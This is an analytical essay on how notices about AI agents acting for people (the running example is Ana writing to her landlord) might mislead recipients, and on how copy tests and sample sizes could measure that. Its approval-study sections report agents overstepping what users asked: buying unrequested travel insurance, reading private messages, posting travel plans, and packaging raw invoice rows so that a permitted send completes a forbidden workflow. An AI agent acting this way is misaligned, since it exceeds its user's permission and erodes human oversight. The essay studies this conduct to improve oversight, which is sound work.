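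Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable, but Amazon has other interests too. It has its own AI shopping products, and it complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. When an agent identifies itself, a shop can use that information to protect its customers or to keep out competitors.

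The European rule wouldn't settle this dispute, because it protects people, not web servers. Under Article 50(1), Comet could load Amazon's product pages without a notice, but it would need one if it wrote to a human seller on the site to ask about a scratched table.

### When Ana would rather not be named

Suppose Ana's agent contacts ten landlords to ask what they charge. If she phoned them herself, she could ask without giving her name. The Commission's guidance on agents makes no exception for casual enquiries, so her app would have to disclose her identity to ten strangers, nine of whom she will never deal with. A landlord inclined to discriminate could infer her ethnicity from her name before Ana had seen the flat. Someone asking a clinic about a treatment would have even more reason to object to being identified.

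The experiment on agents that pass on private information gives this objection some support, since senders and recipients were less comfortable with an agent sending a message that fully identified the sender. But those messages contained private details, so the result may not apply to a name attached to a question about rent.

The Commission doesn't specify how precisely the agent has to identify the principal. The agent could sensibly give more detail as the dealings progress. While Ana is only asking about prices, it could describe itself as "an AI agent acting for a private tenant", so the landlord knows what kind of party is interested. It would give her name before a viewing or an offer. Human intermediaries already do something similar when they bid at auctions for buyers they don't name.

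Another compromise uses the email fields. Ana's app could give her an address on its own domain that forwards messages to her. The address could pass the domain check and let the landlord reach a responsible human without learning who she is. This would serve the draft's purpose but might not satisfy the Commission, which wants recipients to know who the person is as well as how to contact them.

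### False and incomplete names

A notice that says whom an AI agent acts for can help a fraudster. For example, a fraudster might write to a landlord, "I am an AI agent acting for Ana, who has changed banks. Please return her deposit to the new account." This gives the landlord an innocent explanation for the unfamiliar address and the stiff prose. Landlords who have learned to trust such notices will be easier to deceive than those who have never seen one.

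The Commission says agents should disclose their identity in a verifiable way as far as feasible. It suggests using the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app for storing official electronic credentials, which could hold proof of an agent's identity and permissions. If the credential showed that Ana's agent may arrange repairs but not change the lease, the landlord would know not to rely on its agreement to the repair clause. But landlords would need software that could check the credential, and they would have to read the result.

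An agent can also satisfy the rule by truthfully naming the person it acts for, while leaving out the important fact that its provider has a stake in the outcome, such as a commission on new leases.

### What "on behalf of Ana" might convey

"On behalf of" is an everyday phrase that could lead the landlord to believe any of the following:

- Ana asked for this message.
- Ana has read it.
- Ana will honour whatever the agent agrees to.
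- The agent puts Ana's interests first.

If the agent replies under a standing instruction, the first is true only in a loose sense, since she gave the instruction months ago, and the second is false. The third may be in dispute if the agent accepts a term she never saw, and the fourth depends on the provider. "Sent by an AI agent on behalf of" the student would have been accurate on the Virginia Tech students' emails, but a professor who took it to mean that the student had checked the email would have been wrong.

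The Commission defends its rule on grounds of accountability, and Chuang and Gustafsson defend theirs by the need to reach a human. Neither argument is based on a test of how recipients interpret a disclosure that names whom the agent acts for.

Bargaining experiments provide indirect evidence about whether the landlord would treat Ana differently if her agent named her. In studies by Dvorak and colleagues and by Godazgar and colleagues, people gave an AI counterpart less even when they knew that it was, or might be, deciding for a human. The landlord might therefore know that Ana will pay the rent and still offer her agent a worse deal. But the humans behind the AI in those games were anonymous strangers, and a landlord who has known Ana for years may treat her agent more generously once they know it is hers.

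## Which categories would people understand correctly, and how could that be tested?

Naming Ana settles whom the agent acts for, but the landlord still needs the other four facts. A notice could try to convey them in at least three ways:

- a yes/no notice, such as "AI was used"
- tiers by share of work, such as "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated"
- a short statement of roles, such as "An AI agent sent this for Ana. She did not review it."

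Suppose each of Ana's five emails reaches her landlord from an unfamiliar address, signed "Ana", with a notice at the foot:

| Case | Yes/no notice | Tier | Statement of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI corrects spelling | AI was used | AI-assisted | Ana wrote this. AI corrected the spelling. |
| 2. AI drafts, Ana reads and sends | AI was used | AI-generated | AI wrote this for Ana. She approved it. |
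| 3. Ana taps "approve" unread | AI was used | AI-generated | AI wrote this for Ana. She approved it. |
| 4. Standing instruction | AI was used | AI-generated | An AI agent sent this for Ana. She did not review it. |
| 5. Agent negotiates and accepts | AI was used | AI-generated | An AI agent sent this for Ana. She did not review it. |

AI wrote nearly all the words in cases 2 to 5, so all four emails are in the upper tier. The statement of roles is the same whether Ana reads the draft or taps without reading, because her app can't detect whether she read it.

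### What the landlord would believe

If the disclosure said "AI was used", the landlord would have to guess all five facts in all five cases. None of the experiments described so far tested that wording, so this is an inference. The other two schemes would probably do better. In the table, "data" marks predictions that rest on experiments, and the other predictions are inferences.

| Case | Tier | Statement of roles |
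|---|---|---|
| 1. AI corrects spelling | Wrong: wording, for about half of readers (data). Guess: the rest | Right: all five |
| 2. AI drafts, Ana reads and sends | Right: wording (data). Wrong: human or machine. Guess: the rest | Right: all five |
| 3. Ana taps "approve" unread | Right: wording (data), human or machine. Guess: the rest | Right: whom it acts for, wording, approval, who answers for it. Wrong: human or machine |
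| 4. Standing instruction | Right: wording (data), human or machine. Guess: the rest | Right: human or machine, whom it acts for, wording, approval. Guess: who answers for it |
| 5. Agent negotiates and accepts | Right: wording (data), human or machine. Wrong: terms. Guess: the rest | Right: human or machine, whom it acts for, wording, approval. Guess: terms, who answers for it |

The data cover only who wrote the words, and they come from headlines and short texts, not messages that agents sent. People tend to take "AI-generated" to mean that AI wrote everything, which is true in cases 2 to 5. They disagree about what "AI assistance" means. Among Rae's respondents whose answers were clear enough to sort, 53% thought that AI had done the writing. A landlord who read the label that way would wrongly conclude that AI wrote Ana's email when it had only corrected her spelling.

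The evidence for the prediction about terms in case 5 is less direct. Readers in Altay and Gilardi's study tended to think a person had still chosen the topic of an AI-written article. By analogy, a landlord might think Ana chose the repair clause that her agent accepted without asking her.

The statement of roles looks best, but it has the least evidence behind it. The closest evidence is the FTC's finding that shoppers didn't misread claims such as "Made in U.S. of U.S. and imported parts", but that finding was about goods, not actions.

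There is also a limit on each scheme that doesn't depend on psychology. When two different emails carry the same notice, a landlord with nothing else to go on has to believe the same thing about both. The table shows in how many of the five cases even a perfectly shrewd landlord could be right:

| What the landlord wants to know | Yes/no notice | Tiers | Statement of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a human or a machine on the other end? | 3 | 4 | 4 |
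| Who chose the wording? | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Did Ana approve this email? | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Did Ana read this email? | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The landlord can't judge whether Ana approved an email any better from the tiers than from "AI was used", because "AI-generated" covers two emails that she approved and two that she didn't. With statements of roles, the landlord can get approval right every time, but can't judge whether Ana read the email any better than with the tiers. If the landlord mainly cares whether she read it, the advantage of statements of roles depends on how reliably approval indicates reading.

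### How carefully people check what agents propose

Several studies from 2026 measured how well people check the actions an agent proposes. The participants were in Ana's position, not the landlord's.

The largest test involved Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. The agent used to ask its user's permission before steps such as running a command. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

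Anthropic published the result to justify having software, rather than the user, review commands, so a poor human score helped its case. The testers' own files were also not at risk. Even so, people could refuse much more often than 13.6% of the time and still be careless.

People outside the software industry did better in a simulation of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, including sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

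Participants did distinguish between requests, since 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible, as a participant might have been glad of the $12 travel insurance that nobody had asked the agent to buy. But 35% let it read private messages, which had nothing to do with the day's tasks.

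People's understanding also depends on how a prompt presents an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains raw rows.

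In one study, 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. Participants who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the bad actions and answered 57% of the comprehension questions correctly. Another group saw the user's original instruction and a sentence explaining what the action would do in light of the earlier steps. They approved 24.2% of the bad actions and answered 82% of the questions correctly, but took a median of 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt.

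From these figures we can work out what an approval is worth as evidence. Suppose that one in ten of an agent's proposals is bad:

| Who approved | Share of acceptable actions approved | Share of bad actions approved | Share of approved actions that are still bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users and testers | About 97% | 86.4% | 9% |
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 6% |
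| Members of the public, asked about every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 5% |
| Volunteers who saw the consequences | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3% |

The first row is rough, because the 97% covers all prompts that real users saw, while the 86.4% comes from the testers. It suggests that human approval of a coding agent's commands cuts the share of bad actions only from 10% to 9%. Approval by people who saw the consequences cuts that share by more than two thirds, but a notice reading "approved" would be the same in both cases.

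Some approvals don't involve a decision about the particular action. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the way users approve actions was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of the 105, the user had approved everything in advance. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. If Ana's app has a similar button, "approved by Ana" might mean only that she tapped it in March.

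### Whether "approved" would mislead the landlord

Ana might check an email to her landlord better than a programmer checks commands, because the email is short, in plain language and sent in her name. People do look harder at some requests. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. The students at Virginia Tech who complained that an agent had emailed a professor without a preview clearly wanted to check the email first.

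But people who want to look can still miss mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. Participants were often very confident when they had missed the hidden faults. Ana could therefore read a draft, honestly tell the landlord that she had checked it, and still have missed a wrong date.

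People may also approve prompts out of habit. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Ana could easily approve the tenth message about the radiators without reviewing it.

A landlord who reads "She approved it" will probably conclude that Ana has read the email and stands behind it. If she tapped to approve it without looking, the landlord is still right that she stands behind it, because the tap was her decision, but wrong that she has read it. In that case, "approved" could be deceptive under the FTC's test if a significant minority of people took it to mean "read". Nobody has measured how many people do, but it is probably more than a few.

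"She did not review it" doesn't have this problem. If Ana never opened the message, her app can record that with certainty, and the landlord is unlikely to read much more into the sentence. A statement of roles is therefore more trustworthy when it says that nobody checked than when it says that somebody did. One remedy is to replace "approved" with what the app can record, such as "Ana opened this draft before it was sent" or "Ana set the rent figure". Landlords might still take "opened" to mean "read", and it would take a test to find out how many do.

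### What makes a copy test sound

According to the FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002), copy tests, like those the FTC ran on "Made in USA" claims, are the strongest outside evidence of what an advertisement implies. The FTC has also run experiments on disclosures, such as a 2004 test of notices about what mortgage brokers are paid.

The most important feature of a good copy test is a control group. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a guide for American judges, gives an example where 40% of people who see an advertisement believe its deceptive claim. That figure alone doesn't show that the advertisement misled them. Some may have already believed the claim, guessed, or agreed because the question was leading. If 8% of a randomly chosen control group, who see the same advertisement without the claim, also believe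 it, the claim accounts for the 32-point difference.

In a case about Aspercreme, a pain-relief cream that contained no aspirin, 17% of people who saw its advertisement named aspirin as an ingredient, compared with 1% of those who saw a rival cream's advertisement (Andrews and Maronick, 1995, *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation*). A control like this is even more important for AI notices, because people already have strong assumptions about who writes emails.

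A badly chosen control can hide the effect. Stouffer, the food company in Andrews and Maronick's title, defended its advertisements for low-calorie frozen meals against the charge that they falsely implied a low sodium content. Its control was an advertisement with the sodium claim removed but the language about healthy eating left in. The judge objected that the remaining language still suggested low sodium and called it "a control that assured the outcome". For Ana's email, "Sent from my phone" would be a similarly poor control, because it suggests that a person typed the message. A standard line about confidentiality would take up the same space without suggesting whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

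The questions should run from general to specific, so the early ones don't suggest answers to the later ones. Closed questions should include a "don't know" option, and researchers should vary the order of the answers, since people who read a list on a screen tend to pick the first item. In the Stouffer case, the FTC's researchers also asked a control question about sugar, which the advertisements didn't mention, to find out how many people would say yes regardless of what the advertisements said.

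Somebody has to sort the answers to open-ended questions, and people can sort the same answers differently. In a lawsuit over orange juice, an expert reported that 43% of respondents thought an advertisement showed fresh-squeezed juice, but the judge read the same answers and counted no more than 15%. Diamond and colleagues recommend having several people sort the answers without knowing what the researchers hope to find.

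### How much misunderstanding is too much

Neither the FTC nor the courts have a fixed percentage of consumers who must be misled, though the Firestone case suggests that 10 or 15% of buyers can be enough. Companies that sue competitors over implied claims must show that "a not insubstantial number of consumers" hold the false belief, according to the Advertising Claim Substantiation Handbook's *Implied Claims and Communication Surveys*. Diamond and colleagues mention a trademark case in which 51.9% of the test group and 26.5% of the control group were confused, a net 25.4%. A notice that causes a false belief in 15% or more of recipients, after subtracting the control group's rate, would therefore be in the range that has caused trouble for advertisers.

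But subtraction shows only whether a disclosure misleads people, not whether it informs them. An advertisement is at fault if it creates a false belief, but a disclosure can also fail by leaving one uncorrected. Suppose 80% of landlords with no notice believe that Ana wrote an email that came from AI, and 40% still believe it after reading "AI was used". The 40-point drop shows that the notice isn't misleading landlords overall, but two in five are still mistaken. Researchers should report both the net figure and the percentage who hold the false belief after reading the notice.

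### An experiment on messages and actions

A test of the three schemes could work like this:

1. Recruit people who deal with strangers' requests, such as small landlords, letting agents and shopkeepers. The judge in the Stouffer case cared a great deal about whether the sample matched the advertisement's audience.
2. Assign each participant at random to one of Ana's five cases, with a scripted history that settles what really happened.
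3. Assign each participant at random to one of five notices: the confidentiality line, "AI was used", a tier, a statement of roles with "approved", or a statement of roles with "opened this draft".
4. Show one text and one action in a realistic inbox, in random order. The text could be Ana's email about the heating. The action could be a repair visit that appears in the landlord's calendar, or a reply that accepts a lease term.
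5. Ask, "In your own words, how did this come about, and who did what?"
6. Ask a closed question about each of the five facts, with a "don't know" option, and one control question about something that no notice mentions.
7. Ask what the participant would do next, such as accept, refuse or write back to Ana.

Scoring each answer as right, wrong or "don't know" separates confident mistakes from uncertainty. The analysis should include participants who overlooked the notice, because being overlooked is one way a notice can fail. Excluding them would make every notice look more effective than it is.

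The experiment would include actions because labels designed for content may make little sense on them. A calendar entry, for example, has few words that AI could have written. Someone who sees "AI-generated" beside a plumber's visit might conclude that AI chose the time, or that the visit isn't real. "An AI agent booked this for Ana" seems much harder to misread, but that is a guess the experiment would test.

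"Approved" needs its own test because its accuracy depends on what senders do. A separate group would take Ana's place and approve or correct a series of drafts from an agent. One draft would contain a planted error, such as an offer of $1,250 a month when the instructions set a limit of $1,150. Recipients would then see the approved message and estimate how many of 100 people approving such drafts would catch a wrong figure. If they estimated 90 and the true number was 50, "approved" would be misleading them, and researchers could check whether "opened this draft" brought the estimate closer to the true number.

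### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose that 60% of people understand who approved a message under one notice and 70% do under another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists, known as 80% power, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of people needed in each group is

(1.960 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.842 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30))² / 0.10² ≈ 356.

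The 1.960 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.842 to the 80% power. The 0.65 is the average of the two percentages, and the 0.10 is the difference between them. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements are expensive to detect:

| Correct under one notice | Correct under the other | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 1,471 |
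| 60% | 70% | 356 |
| 60% | 80% | 82 |

Testing five notices with 356 people each would take 1,780 participants. But five notices allow ten pairwise comparisons, which makes at least one false positive quite likely. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by ten is a simple, cautious correction, and it raises the requirement to about 605 people per notice, or a little over 3,000 in all. Looking for a 10-point difference separately within each of Ana's five cases would take five times as many. Pooling the cases for the main comparison would avoid that increase, and any differences between cases could be treated as leads for a later study.

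The studies of approval show how smaller samples can leave a result uncertain. Hossain and colleagues had 20 volunteers per type of prompt. Participants approved 32.5% of bad actions when they had a full log of the agent's steps and 24.2% when they had the same facts organised around the consequences. The difference was about eight points, but the plausible range after adjustment ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organising the facts around the consequences may have made no difference.
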